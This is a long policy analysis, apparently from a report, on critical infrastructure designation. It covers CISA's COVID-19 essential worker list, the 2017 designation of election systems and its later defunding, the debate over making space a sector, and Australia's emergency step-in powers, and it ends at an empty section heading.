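| 3.0 | 17 April 2020 | Covered contractors as well as employees |
| 3.1 | 19 May 2020 | Recognised that health concerns might keep some essential workers at home |
| 4.0 | 18 August 2020 | Added schools; shifted the emphasis from access to work to safety at work |
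| 4.1 | 5 August 2021 | Left the jobs largely unchanged; encouraged vaccination |

### How companies asked for additions

A company in an organised sector could ask for a change through its SCC or its lead agency, and anyone else could write to CISA. CISA met infrastructure operators around the time it issued version 2.0, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA updates guidance on essential workers in COVID-19 crisis*. In its letter *CISA Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce Should Be Amended*, Gun Owners of America responded to the agency's invitation to suggest changes and asked it to add the firearms industry.

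In the Bloomberg report *What makes a business essential?*, Natter (2020) found that the battery maker Energizer had hired a Washington law firm to seek a place on the list, and that groups for chicken producers and waste companies had also enlisted lobbyists. Coal companies got their industry added after the first version left it out. Groups representing beer, wine and liquor had not won a place by mid-April.

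The coal industry may have been left out of Version 1.0 partly because coal mining had no council of its own. The list had detailed entries for electricity, petroleum and gas, which all belong to subsectors with councils. Coal's trade group had to write in and argue that hospitals depended on reliable coal power. CISA might have overlooked coal anyway in a list written in three days, but an industry that already met regularly with officials was less likely to be left out.

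The councils' own requests are harder to trace because CIPAC allowed them to advise officials without publishing minutes, while lobbyists had to file disclosure forms. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2020), Bennie Thompson, the committee's Democratic chairman, asked CISA to explain its reasons for every category and name everyone who had contacted the agency about it. He had already asked about the process on 31 March, and by 15 April he was asking what had become of that request.

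### Legal force and adoption by the states

The list had no legal force of its own. Krebs told officials that it was advisory and that state and local governments were in charge of the response. In version 2.0, CISA told them to "add or subtract" jobs as they saw fit, according to the law firm Bradley's *CISA Updates Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* (2020). A shop's right to open therefore depended on state or local orders.

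In March and April 2020, 45 states closed non-essential businesses and 44 restricted movement, according to *COVID-19 and gender-based violence service provision in the United States*. Law firms that compared the orders identified at least nine states that incorporated CISA's list or relied heavily on it. Texas was a tenth, as its Executive Order GA-14 had CISA's *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* (2020) attached.

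| How the state used the list | States named |
|---|---|
| Wrote it into an order or relied heavily on it | California, Hawaii, Indiana, Louisiana, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Texas |
| Copied its language or said that the state's own rules conformed to it | Pennsylvania, Washington |
| Made no explicit reference to it | New Jersey, Virginia |

Most of these classifications come from Gibson Dunn, another law firm. Baker Donelson's *CISA Issues Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19 Response* adds Louisiana, Michigan and Ohio, and Bradley adds Maryland. Ten is a minimum, and Akin Gump's *50 State Survey* (2020) and Law360's *Essential Worker Exceptions From State Stay-At-Home Orders* (2020) both refer to "many states" that used the federal list. An exact total would depend on how to count states like Washington, which borrowed CISA's language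 for its own list.

The text of the list varied among the states that adopted it. California's order of 19 March referred to the federal sectors and to CISA's web page, and the state later published its own list of jobs. Michigan adopted only the first version and expressly rejected later ones in an April order, so CISA's addition of gun shops in version 2.0 had no effect there.

Trade associations also cited the list in appeals to governors. On the day the list appeared, WFPA (2020), a trade association of forest owners in Washington state, quoted its entry on timber and paper in a letter to Governor Jay Inslee. NAW, which represents wholesalers, asked all the governors to adopt the list. Although it was advisory, the list could therefore put pressure on a state that had not adopted it, because a governor who closed a listed industry would have to explain why.

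### Meatpacking: from the list to the factory floor

Version 1.0 of the federal list covered meat processing, slaughterhouses and the government inspectors who work in them. Minnesota used the list when Governor Tim Walz ordered residents to stay at home from the night of 27 March. Meatpackers could therefore keep their plants open, including a JBS pork plant in Worthington with more than 2,000 workers.

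CISA's list advised employers to keep workers apart or stagger their shifts where remote work was impossible. The list could not require either, and meatpackers usually stand close together on a fast-moving line. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the workplace safety regulator did not issue detailed advice for meat plants until 26 April, more than five weeks after the list appeared. By then JBS had closed the Worthington plant because of an outbreak. On 28 April President Trump used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to order the agriculture secretary to keep meat plants running. The Worthington plant reopened in early May.

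The CDC counted 16,233 infections and 86 deaths among workers at 239 American meat and poultry plants in April and May 2020. A House committee later obtained figures from the five largest meat companies, which showed at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths in the first year of the pandemic.

The list was not the only cause of these outbreaks. South Dakota never imposed a statewide stay-at-home order, so meatpackers there needed no exemption, yet about a quarter of the employees at Smithfield's pork plant in Sioux Falls had caught the virus by late April. Almost any government would have kept food production going, but the list allowed the plants to open before anyone had worked out how their workers could do the job safely.

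### How many workers the list covered

Estimates of the number of essential workers vary widely. Brookings' *How to protect essential workers during COVID-19* put the number at between 49 million and 62 million at the end of March 2020, based on employment before the outbreak. LMI Institute's *Many U.S. Workers in Critical Occupations in the Fight Against COVID-19* counted more than 100 million, and CISA's own figure in December was about 90 million.

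Part of the difference comes from the revisions, since version 4.0 added teachers and other school staff. Researchers also had to translate the list into statistical categories. CISA had described jobs in ordinary language, such as "workers supporting groceries", and did not specify how far down the supply chain that support extended. The CDC's *About the Essential Worker Code Set* describes a later attempt to match the list to the industry and occupation codes in census data.

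All these figures count people in listed jobs, many of whom worked from home or lost their jobs when demand collapsed. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people went out to work because of the list.

### Travel, protective equipment and vaccines

The list was first used to get workers past travel restrictions. Many employers gave staff letters to show the police. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, advised governors to tell neighbouring states which exemptions and credentials they were using, so utility crews could cross state borders to help each other.

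Easterly (2021), Krebs's successor, wrote in *Advisory Memorandum on Ensuring Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers' Ability to Work* that a common approach had "undoubtedly" made infrastructure more resilient, but CISA offered no comparison to support this. Virginia and New Jersey did not refer to the list in their orders, and their electricity and water systems also kept running. The list may still have spared companies that operate in many states a great deal of confusion, but nobody seems to have measured that.

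Essential status also affected quarantine. From April 2020 the CDC advised that critical infrastructure workers who had been near an infected person could keep working if they had no symptoms and took extra precautions. Other people who had been exposed generally had to stay home for 14 days. The guidance helped keep control rooms and hospitals staffed, but it allowed meatpackers who might be infected to return to the production line.

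The list did less to secure protective equipment. Early in the pandemic, NASEO told governors that energy workers might need priority for tests, masks and cleaning supplies. From version 4.0 onwards, CISA promoted the list as a tool for allocating such supplies, but there is no public figure for how much equipment people received because of it.

The list affected federal policy more directly in the vaccine rollout. CISA gave the CDC the data and occupational codes behind it, and the CDC used them to build its framework for who should be vaccinated first. There were far too few first doses for 90 million people, so in December 2020 the CDC's advisers separated about 30 million frontline workers, such as grocery and factory workers, from essential workers who faced less exposure. They put the frontline workers in the second phase, along with people aged 75 and over. States could choose a different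 order, and in January many moved everyone over 65 ahead of essential workers after the federal health department urged them to open vaccination to that group.

### Deaths among essential workers

The best evidence on deaths by occupation comes from a University of California, San Francisco study of Californians aged 18 to 65, which compared deaths from March to October 2020 with the number expected from earlier years. Deaths were 22 per cent above expectation for the whole age group and 39 per cent above it for food and agricultural workers. The increase was also above average for transport and logistics workers.

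These figures do not isolate the effect of the job. Food workers in California are often poorly paid and live in crowded homes, so some would have caught the virus outside work. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes during the pandemic. But the pattern fits what is known about exposure. *COVID-19 and Essential Workers*, a review of research on their health, reports that better-paid employees in industries such as technology could often work from home, while workers in lower-paid essential industries could not.

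*Racial and ethnic differentials in COVID-19-related job exposures by occupational standing* did not use the category of essential worker because its definition varied so much between states and localities and over time. The study instead classified jobs by whether people could do them from home, which is closer to what determines the risk of infection.

### The criticisms and the replies

Thompson objected to the list's breadth, citing the Brookings estimate that it covered 62 million people. He warned that employers or officials might use it to make people report for work in places where the virus was spreading fast. CISA replied that it had made the list broad on purpose and that states could shorten it. That was reasonable in the first week, when leaving out a supplier could have stopped a hospital or a power station and a state could remove a golf course later. The position weakened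 over time because CISA kept adding jobs without ranking them, which left vaccine planners with a list too long to use as it stood.

Thompson also thought the lobbying had damaged CISA's credibility. Version 2.0 covered gun manufacturers, gun shops and shooting ranges after the National Rifle Association and the main firearms trade group lobbied for their inclusion, according to CBS News' *Trump administration says gun shops are "essential"*. The campaign group Public Citizen accused Trump of using the list to reward his allies. CISA could answer that it had invited suggestions and that some of the additions filled gaps.

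The timing makes it hard to judge how much individual lobbyists achieved. Natter reported that the laundry company Laundrylux hired a firm with close ties to Trump at the end of March and that CISA then added laundries to its list. CISA published version 2.0 on 28 March and did not revise it again until after Natter's article appeared, so the lobbyists had a few days at most. But CISA never published its reasons for each addition, which made suspicions of favouritism hard to disprove.

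The criticism that workers went unprotected has the most evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, refused to issue binding COVID-19 rules in 2020. *Which States and Cities Have Adopted Comprehensive COVID-19 Worker Protections?*, by NELP, a group that campaigns for low-paid workers, reported that Virginia was the first state to issue its own emergency standard and that Oregon and Michigan also issued standards. OSHA replied that existing rules already required employers to keep workplaces free of serious hazards, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court declined to force it to act. CISA had no power over workplace safety and advised employers to follow CDC guidance.

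California adopted emergency workplace rules at the end of 2020, including paid quarantine for workers exposed on the job. But *Worker Perspectives on COVID-19 Risks*, based on interviews with Latino construction workers in Oakland, found that many did not know what benefits they could claim.

Businesses complained most about inconsistency between states. On 25 March dozens of trade associations asked for one uniform definition of critical infrastructure, because a manufacturer that could open in one state might depend on a supplier that had to close in another. Natter found that golfers could play in Virginia but not in Maryland, and that New York closed gun shops but let liquor shops stay open. The National Rifle Association sued New York over the difference.

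States also differed on school staff. By July 2020, according to the Education Commission of the States, Wyoming let teachers teach remotely from school buildings if their superintendents agreed, while Pennsylvania left local authorities to decide which school staff were essential. This variation can be defended on the grounds that infection rates differed between states and that governors, unlike CISA's director, answer to voters for their decisions. That defence is stronger for schools and golf courses than for a supply chain that crosses several states.

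### What existed before March 2020

CISA could write the list in three days because federal law already defined critical infrastructure, presidential policy named the sectors, and the agency knew which trade associations and departments to call for each one. In 2007, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council had also studied which workers each sector would need most in a flu pandemic, so that officials could plan who should get vaccines.

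The existing contacts also spread the list quickly. An email in the Texas Association of Regional Councils' *Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020) shows that homeland security planners across the state had the list, with talking points and answers to common questions, by 2:51 p.m. on the day CISA published it. States that had no time to write their own list could cite the federal one.

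CISA had to improvise when it turned the list of critical sectors into a list of essential jobs. It had no agreed way to rank occupations, no standard codes to describe them and no procedure for judging requests. It also had no arrangement with the workplace safety regulator or the CDC to make worker protection a condition of essential status. These gaps account for much of the later trouble with gun shops, meat plants and vaccines. The agency could have filled some of them before the pandemic by agreeing with each council on a short list of jobs that must continue and having health officials set the conditions for doing them safely.

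## Elections: what designation changed after 2017

Jeh Johnson, the outgoing secretary of homeland security, made election systems a critical infrastructure subsector on 6 January 2017. State officials objected more strongly than any industry had to a recent designation. Eight years later, the federal government withdrew most of the support it had built around the subsector. Nobody publicly revoked the designation, so elections are a good test of what it accomplishes without money and staff.

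### Who can designate

In 2017 the secretary of homeland security could designate election infrastructure as a subsector without a vote by Congress, the states or the voting machine companies. PPD-21, the directive then in force, told the secretary to evaluate the need for changes to the sectors and approve them. The only requirement was to consult the president's homeland security adviser first, according to a question-and-answer sheet that DHS wrote for the announcement and released in 2019 with Johnson's draft memo, *Designation of Election Infrastructure as a Subsector*.

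The 2021 defence authorisation act gave the president the decision on changes to the list of sectors. Under the U.S. Code section *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, the secretary of homeland security must evaluate the list of sectors and subsectors at least every five years and recommend any changes. The president then has 180 days to review the recommendation, revise the list as appropriate and explain the decision to Congress. DHS dated its first evaluation November 2021, which suggests the next one is due around the end of 2026. Congress could also add a sector by passing a law.

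### The decision and the objections

DHS planned to announce the designation three hours after the intelligence agencies published their report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. In his *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), Johnson listed what the designation covered: polling places, storage sites, central counting sites, voter registration databases, voting machines, and the systems that manage elections and report results. He did not list political parties or campaigns, although Russian military hackers had targeted the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign.

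Johnson placed the subsector inside the existing government facilities sector. The DHS directorate that later became CISA already led that sector, so he told it to lead the subsector too.

Johnson acknowledged that many state and local election officials opposed the designation. Three days later NASS (2017), the association of the states' chief election officials, called it "legally and historically unprecedented". NASS argued that the best defence against hackers was local control across thousands of offices with few internet connections. The states had also shared threat information with the federal government throughout 2016, so NASS did not see why they needed a designation to continue.

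Christy McCormick, a member of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body that helps states run elections, objected to the designation's scope. In *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017), she pointed out that Johnson's memo defined election infrastructure as "at least" a long list of items and said it was not limited to them. She also criticised the timing, on a Friday night at the end of an administration. California's secretary of state, Alex Padilla, was less hostile. In *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2017), he welcomed partnerships on security but said the designation raised "important questions".

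Johnson replied that the designation did not mean "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion", and that DHS would help only officials who asked. DHS said states that wanted an exemption could decline to take part. On whether a later administration could reverse the decision, DHS wrote that future presidents could issue their own directives.

These answers dealt with the legal objection, since the designation gave DHS no power over how states run elections. The states still had to decide whether to tell federal officials about weaknesses in their systems. According to Salon's *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, they gradually did so because DHS promised to keep the information confidential. Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center, which works on election law, told ProPublica that this took years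 and depended on hiring people with election experience whom state officials would trust.

### From the label to a working centre

| Step | Date | Time after designation |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | 6 January 2017 | |
| GCC meets and adopts its charter | 14 October 2017 | 9 months |
| DHS-funded ISAC established | February 2018 | 13 months |
| ISAC opens for business | March 2018 | 14 months |
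| SCC created | 2018 | About a year or more |
| Councils approve their first joint plan | February 2020 | 3 years |

Most of these dates come from CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024). The GCC's founding date comes from the Election Assistance Commission's *Elections Government Sector Coordinating Council Established, Charter Adopted* (2017), and the ISAC's opening date comes from County News' *EI-ISAC protects the nation’s voting infrastructure*.

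In most sectors the owners sit on the SCC, but state and local governments run elections, so their officials sat on the GCC. The first GCC meeting, in Atlanta, brought together DHS, the Election Assistance Commission, state and local officials, and their associations, including NASS, which had objected to the designation nine months earlier. The SCC represented private companies, mainly the makers of voting equipment and software. In August 2017 the commission and DHS had held a two-hour briefing for these vendors on how they could take part.

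The GCC recommended creating the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC). The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that already ran the Multi-State ISAC, set it up. Using an existing organization probably saved months, because it already had a 24-hour operations centre and a contract with DHS. The EI-ISAC was running about eight months before the November 2018 midterm elections.

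### Services in 2018, 2020 and 2024

Before the January 2017 designation, several states already used DHS's free scans of their internet-facing systems, and the department also offered deeper tests. The designation let DHS give election offices priority for these services over applicants outside critical infrastructure.

Federal help then grew. CISA tried to break into state systems to find weaknesses, ran exercises that simulated disasters on election day, and gave secretaries of state regular secret-level briefings. It also paid for sensors to detect suspicious traffic on election networks. The Brennan Center (2026) testified to Congress that this monitoring also let participants see patterns of activity across the country. From 2018 the federal government ran a war room at each national election to exchange information with the states, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political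 Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

In 2020 CISA added a web page that corrected rumours about voting. After the presidential election, leaders of the GCC and the SCC issued a joint statement calling it the most secure in American history. President Trump, who claimed that the vote had been rigged, dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, five days later. The councils had given companies and state officials of both parties a way to speak together at little cost. But Republicans criticised CISA for years over its work against misinformation, and this hostility later affected its ordinary technical help to election offices.

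By July 2024 the EI-ISAC had more than 3,500 members. The United States has roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions, many of them small towns, so most had probably not joined. The EI-ISAC also dealt with physical threats, sending out advice on handling mail after suspicious letters, at least one containing fentanyl, reached election offices in November 2023. CISA had an election security adviser in each of its regions.

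On election day in 2024, the centre ran an online situation room where members could report problems as they happened. Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* reports that Maine's cybersecurity director learned there of harmful websites and blocked them before they could attack the state's election-related systems. A former DHS official said in CBN News' *Security Expert* (2026) that there were also more than 100 bomb threats against voting locations that day.

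The Maine case is the most specific public evidence that the centre helped, but it comes from Shenna Bellows, Maine's secretary of state, who chaired the centre's executive committee. Nobody knows whether the attacks would have succeeded. No public study compares election offices that joined the centre with those that did not.

### The loss of money and staff from 2025

In February 2025 CISA left its reserved seat empty at a meeting of state election directors. Soon afterwards it put more than a dozen election staff on leave, Newsday reported. On 4 March CISA (2025) told Representative Joseph Morelle that it had paused all election-specific work during an internal review and ended its funding for the EI-ISAC. DHS had decided that the centre's federally funded work "no longer effectuates Department priorities". The cuts to the EI-ISAC and the Multi-State ISAC totalled about $10 million a year.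 On 7 March DHS also terminated CIPAC, so the election councils lost their confidential joint meetings.

The agency promised Morelle that election offices would still get the same support as other sectors, including security assessments and exercises. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report, several secretaries of state later said that CISA had not offered live exercises or break-in tests before the 2026 midterms. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testers. California learned in September 2025 that CISA was leaving a joint task force that supported county election offices.

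Many of the officials who complained publicly were Democrats. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said CISA had kept checking his state's public websites for free, although he agreed that it had cut back. He had also hired one of its departing election advisers. But the concern was not purely partisan. NASS's bipartisan executive board had asked DHS to keep supporting the EI-ISAC, which was created after the designation that NASS had called unprecedented in 2017.

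The Center for Internet Security kept the EI-ISAC going by charging for membership. In the 2025 elections it could not run the situation room, which had relied on a DHS platform, so it sent members a report every two hours instead. Paul Lux, a Florida elections supervisor, said some small offices would find it nearly impossible to pay even $1,000 a year. He said 500 election offices had signed up by late 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 3,500, which may have included companies, and the center was still serving offices that had not paid. But the Multi-State ISAC, whose paid membership now includes the EI-ISAC, also shrank from 18,574 members to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

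Congress tried to reverse the cut in April 2026 by directing CISA, in the explanatory statement for the DHS funding act, to continue the EI-ISAC and keep its regional election advisers. Such statements are not law, but agencies usually follow them. Just over four months later, Padilla and Morelle wrote in a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026) that the centre had not received any of the more than $39.6 million that Congress had provided. Padilla was asking DHS to pay for the kind of help he had questioned as California's secretary of state.

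By August the administration was trying to rebuild the election security infrastructure it had dismantled, according to Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted*. CISA published a 13-page election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote and more than a month later than the homeland security secretary had promised. Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, said the plan came too late and that he would rather have had more federal money for cybersecurity. On election day the agency cancelled its usual briefing for journalists, though a spokesperson said it had the experts and tools to respond to attacks, according to Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026).

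Money will not quickly repair the relationship. ProPublica reported that the administration had declassified sensitive material that states had given to CISA, and that some state officials would no longer share information with the agency. Two anonymous former officials also said that DHS appointees had asked CISA in 2025 to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and send the findings to the White House without telling the manufacturer about any flaws. CISA's staff said this was impossible, and the appointees eventually dropped the request. If the officials' account is right, the request came closer to what states had feared than anything DHS did in the first years after the designation. Johnson's assurance that the designation gave DHS no new control over elections did not bind later officials to keep the states' information confidential.

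A new administration was able to reverse the designation in practice by moving staff and ending a grant, without a new directive. People who asked in 2017 whether the designation could be reversed had assumed that a new administration would have to cancel it. The 2021 act wrote the SRMAs' duties into law but did not prevent such cuts, because it left agencies wide discretion over how much to spend on each sector. A designation by Congress would be just as easy to reverse this way unless Congress also set aside money that the agency had to spend.

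### What came with the label and what had to be paid for

| Benefit | What it depended on | After March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential joint meetings | Designation and CIPAC | Lost until DHS created ANCHOR-CI in mid-2026 |
| Secrecy for weaknesses reported to DHS | The 2002 law on critical infrastructure information | Still in law, but some states no longer trusted DHS |
| Priority for federal help | Designation | Worth little while CISA had paused its election work |
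| Break-in tests, exercises and advisers | CISA's staff | Mostly gone in many states |
| Free alerts and a situation room | A DHS grant | Paid membership, with no situation room in 2025 |

Designation also widened the Treasury's power to impose sanctions. In December 2016 President Obama had already allowed it to sanction hackers who tampered with information to interfere in an election. Designation let it also sanction those behind significant attacks on the computers that support election systems, such as the theft of personal data from a voter register. This wider power did not depend on grants or on election specialists at CISA. But DHS said only that it "may serve to deter" attackers, and there is no public evidence that it did.

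The designation probably helped most indirectly, by giving DHS a reason to bring together officials who had not worked with it before and giving those officials a forum to ask for the EI-ISAC. Congress and DHS could have funded an elections centre without the designation, just as DHS already funded the Multi-State ISAC.

### Why space did not become a sector

Satellites provide navigation, timing and communications to many industries, and advocates have argued for years that space should be the seventeenth sector. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) came close to agreeing when it told President Biden that its findings "highlight an opportunity" to designate space, subject to a further review. The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, written by supporters of a space sector, overstates this by calling it a recommendation. In 2023 CSC 2.0, which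 continued the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, interviewed more than 30 experts and concluded that designation would close gaps in protection and show that space security was a priority.

The White House had doubts about making space a sector. Chris Inglis, then national cyber director, said he did not expect it to happen because "risk does not neatly align to sector boundaries", according to README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin*. A satellite operator may already belong to the communications sector or the defence industrial base, and a new sector could add a second set of meetings and plans without making its satellites safer. The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's largest trade group, also opposed the idea. It told the national security adviser that it worried about new requirements and regulatory burdens, according to Defense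 Daily's *AIA Takes Stance Against Space as a Critical Infrastructure Sector*. When Biden replaced the old directive in April 2024, he left space off the list of sectors.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, blames the difficulty of choosing a lead agency. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, he said the effort was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because everyone in government had to agree on the lead agency. NASA, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Transportation Department all have responsibilities in space. Hayden now works for a government contractor and was describing the process from memory, but the law supports his account. Since 2021, the president has had to decide whether to add a sector, and the president's staff normally consult every interested department before presenting that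 decision.

Johnson avoided that dispute in 2017 because he was creating a subsector, his own department already led the parent sector, and the directive let him decide after a single consultation. The Russian campaign also gave him an urgent reason to act. State officials objected strongly but could not stop him, whereas the aerospace companies could appeal to a White House that was already doubtful.

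Inside Cybersecurity reported that Trump's March 2025 order to review Memorandum 22 reopened the question of whether to make space a sector. No president had done so by late November 2026. Space companies may now get some of the benefits of designation without it, through an industry council under ANCHOR-CI.

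## Australia: compulsory step-in powers

American infrastructure councils rely on companies choosing to take part. Australia has voluntary networks too, but its government can also order a company to act in an emergency. During a serious cyberattack, it can send its own specialists into the company's computer systems. These step-in powers come from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament extended in 2021 and 2024. As of late November 2026, there is no public record of a minister using them.

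### From a register of owners to emergency powers

The Act came into force in July 2018 to deal with a narrower problem: the government feared that foreign involvement in Australian infrastructure could lead to espionage, sabotage or coercion, according to the Minister for Home Affairs' *Explanatory Statement* (2018). Parliament created a confidential register of who owned and ran important assets, and let the government demand information from owners and direct them to act. At first the Act covered only electricity, gas, water and ports, according to AustLII, a legal information service.

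That original power to direct owners is slow. Under the Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), as in force on 4 June 2026, the minister must first negotiate with the company in good faith and obtain an adverse assessment of it under the law governing the domestic intelligence agency. The company and the state governments concerned then normally have at least 28 days to respond to a draft direction. This could work when a port plans to let a risky foreign supplier maintain its cranes, but it is too slow for a ransomware attack, which can shut a port in an afternoon.

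The Australian Government's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* introduced the emergency powers. It also deleted the words "to national security" from the statement of purpose in the law it amended, so that law now deals with risks to infrastructure in general. Parliament's intelligence committee had recommended passing the emergency powers and a duty to report cyber incidents first. Companies had objected to other duties, mainly on risk management, and these followed in a second act in 2022.

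### Eleven sectors

The Act lists 11 critical infrastructure sectors: communications, data storage or processing, financial services and markets, water and sewerage, energy, health care and medical, higher education and research, food and grocery, transport, space technology, and defence industry. Unlike the American list, it is set in statute and includes space.

Most duties apply only to assets that meet a threshold. A water utility's network counts if it serves at least 100,000 connections, and a hospital counts if it has a general intensive care unit. Owners generally must register these assets. Many must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it seriously disrupts an essential service, and within 72 hours if it has a lesser effect. Some must also keep a written programme for managing all kinds of risk.

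Coverage is narrower in practice than on paper. *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026), which the Act required, listed the duties for space technology and defence industry as "not turned on". The Act also excludes assets owned by the federal government unless the minister brings them in, so it would normally not cover the Medicare portal involved in an OpenAI incident in 2026.

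### What the minister must establish first

The process starts with the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, its most senior official, who applies to the home affairs minister for an authorisation. The minister must be satisfied of four things:

1. An incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
2. It has affected, or is likely to affect, the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of at least one critical infrastructure asset.
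3. There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
4. No existing federal, state or territory regulation could provide a practical and effective response.

If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the minister does not have to establish the third point.

Once a critical asset is affected, the powers can extend to other assets in the 11 sectors, including those below the thresholds. The government could therefore give orders to a small software supplier during an attack on a large bank.

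If putting an authorisation in writing would take too long, the minister can give it orally. The minister must then record it and send a copy to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the watchdog for Australia's intelligence agencies, within 48 hours. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, but the minister can issue a new one.

### The three powers

A direction to give information is the easiest to authorise, because the minister has to show only that such directions are likely to help the response, not that the company has been uncooperative. The authorisation covers the whole incident, and the secretary then decides what to ask. According to *Government Assistance*, guidance from the regulator (the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre), the secretary can ask only for what is needed to decide whether to use other powers. This could include an asset's weak points and the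 other services that depend on it.

A direction to act is an order to do, or stop doing, something specific. For example, the government could order a water utility to disconnect its treatment plant from the internet. The minister approves each direction individually and must be satisfied that the company is "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps" to respond. The direction must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. In judging proportionality, the minister must consider the direction's effect on the company's business and on the asset. The government cannot order a company to hack the attackers.

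The most intrusive power is the intervention request, which goes to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. The company cannot refuse it. ASD staff can enter the company's systems, install software, copy or delete data, change how a computer works, disconnect it from the network or take it away. The minister must be satisfied that directing the company to act would not work, and the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. The police may help ASD staff, but the Act does not authorise force against people.

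| | Information | Action | ASD intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | Serious cyber incident only |
| Who must agree | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister, plus the minister for privacy law if the order requires disclosure of personal information | Home affairs minister, prime minister and defence minister |
| Consultation, unless the delay would defeat the purpose | Secretary consults the company | Company has 24 hours to comment on a draft | Company has 24 hours to comment on a draft |
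| Maximum penalty for refusing | 150 penalty units | Two years in prison, 120 penalty units or both | Civil penalty for not helping the ASD |

A penalty unit was worth A$330 in early 2026, and a court can fine a company up to five times the stated maximum. Refusing a direction to give information could therefore cost a company about A$247,500, which is very little for a bank or a cloud provider. Defying a direction to act is a criminal offence with an even smaller maximum corporate fine, but it probably worries executives more because of the publicity.

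A direction to act also protects a company that follows it in good faith from damages suits by customers and business partners. American utilities get similar protection under the energy secretary's emergency orders. ASD staff are also immune when they act in good faith, so a company that loses business because of their mistake may have nobody to sue. The Act provides compensation only where the government has acquired property.

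The minister reports to Parliament each year on how often the government used the powers. The Inspector-General can examine what ASD staff did, and Parliament's intelligence committee also receives reports. The existence of an authorisation can be secret if revealing it could harm national security, so the public might not learn of a case until well afterwards.

### Optus, Medibank and DP World

In September 2022 hackers stole the personal details of nearly 10 million current and former customers of the telephone company Optus. The next month hackers took data on 9.7 million people from the health insurer Medibank, and later published some customers' medical information. Both companies worked with the ASD and the federal police, so a minister would have struggled to show that they were unwilling or unable to respond. ASD staff also could not have recovered data that the hackers had already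 copied.

The government had more trouble dealing with the consequences. Ministers complained that Optus took days to tell officials whose Medicare numbers had leaked. The power to demand information was a poor fit because it was meant to help officials decide whether to intervene, and they wanted the numbers to protect customers. The government also had to change telecommunications regulations before Optus could give customers' identity document numbers to banks, which needed them to watch for fraud. In February 2023 the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, called the law "bloody useless" in a cyber incident. She was arguing for stronger powers, but these two episodes support her complaint.

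The port operator DP World was hacked in November 2023, two days after the ransomware attack on ICBC's New York broker-dealer. The company disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet, so it had already taken the most drastic step that a minister might have ordered. The disconnection stopped lorries from collecting containers at ports that handled about 40 per cent of the country's container trade. Federal officials coordinated the response with the company and other industries, and DP World reopened the terminals three days later.

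The three cases show that large Australian companies usually cooperate after an attack, as American companies do without such a law. The possibility of an order may have made the Australian companies more willing to cooperate, but nobody has published evidence either way.

### The 2024 extension beyond cyberattacks

Until 2024 the government could use the three powers only after a cyber incident. On 8 November 2023, a network fault after a software upgrade cut off about 10 million Optus customers and blocked some emergency calls. None of the powers applied because nobody had attacked the company.

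The Office of Impact Analysis (2024) published a comparison of three options: leaving the law unchanged, amending it, or relying on closer cooperation through the Trusted Information Sharing Network, Australia's voluntary forum for infrastructure companies. The stated aim was an "industry-led response" with government support where necessary. Parliament amended the law in November. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the changes widened the assistance powers "to all types of incidents (beyond cyber)".

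This is true of directions to give information and directions to act, but the ASD can still intervene only in a cyber incident. The ASD's permitted actions all involve computers, so a wider power would have been little use in a flood. It could have been useful in a software failure like the one at Optus, where the government can now give orders but cannot send in the ASD.

Two other changes in the law address the 2022 data thefts. Under Schedule 1 of the amending act (Australian Government, 2024), a data storage system that holds "business critical data" now counts as part of a critical asset if the same company runs it in connection with that asset and a failure there could affect the asset. Personal information about 20,000 or more people is business critical data. The minister can also order a company to disclose personal information to another company for a specified purpose, if the minister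 responsible for privacy law agrees. The government could have used this power to make Optus give the banks its customers' document numbers without first changing the regulations.

### The technology companies' objections

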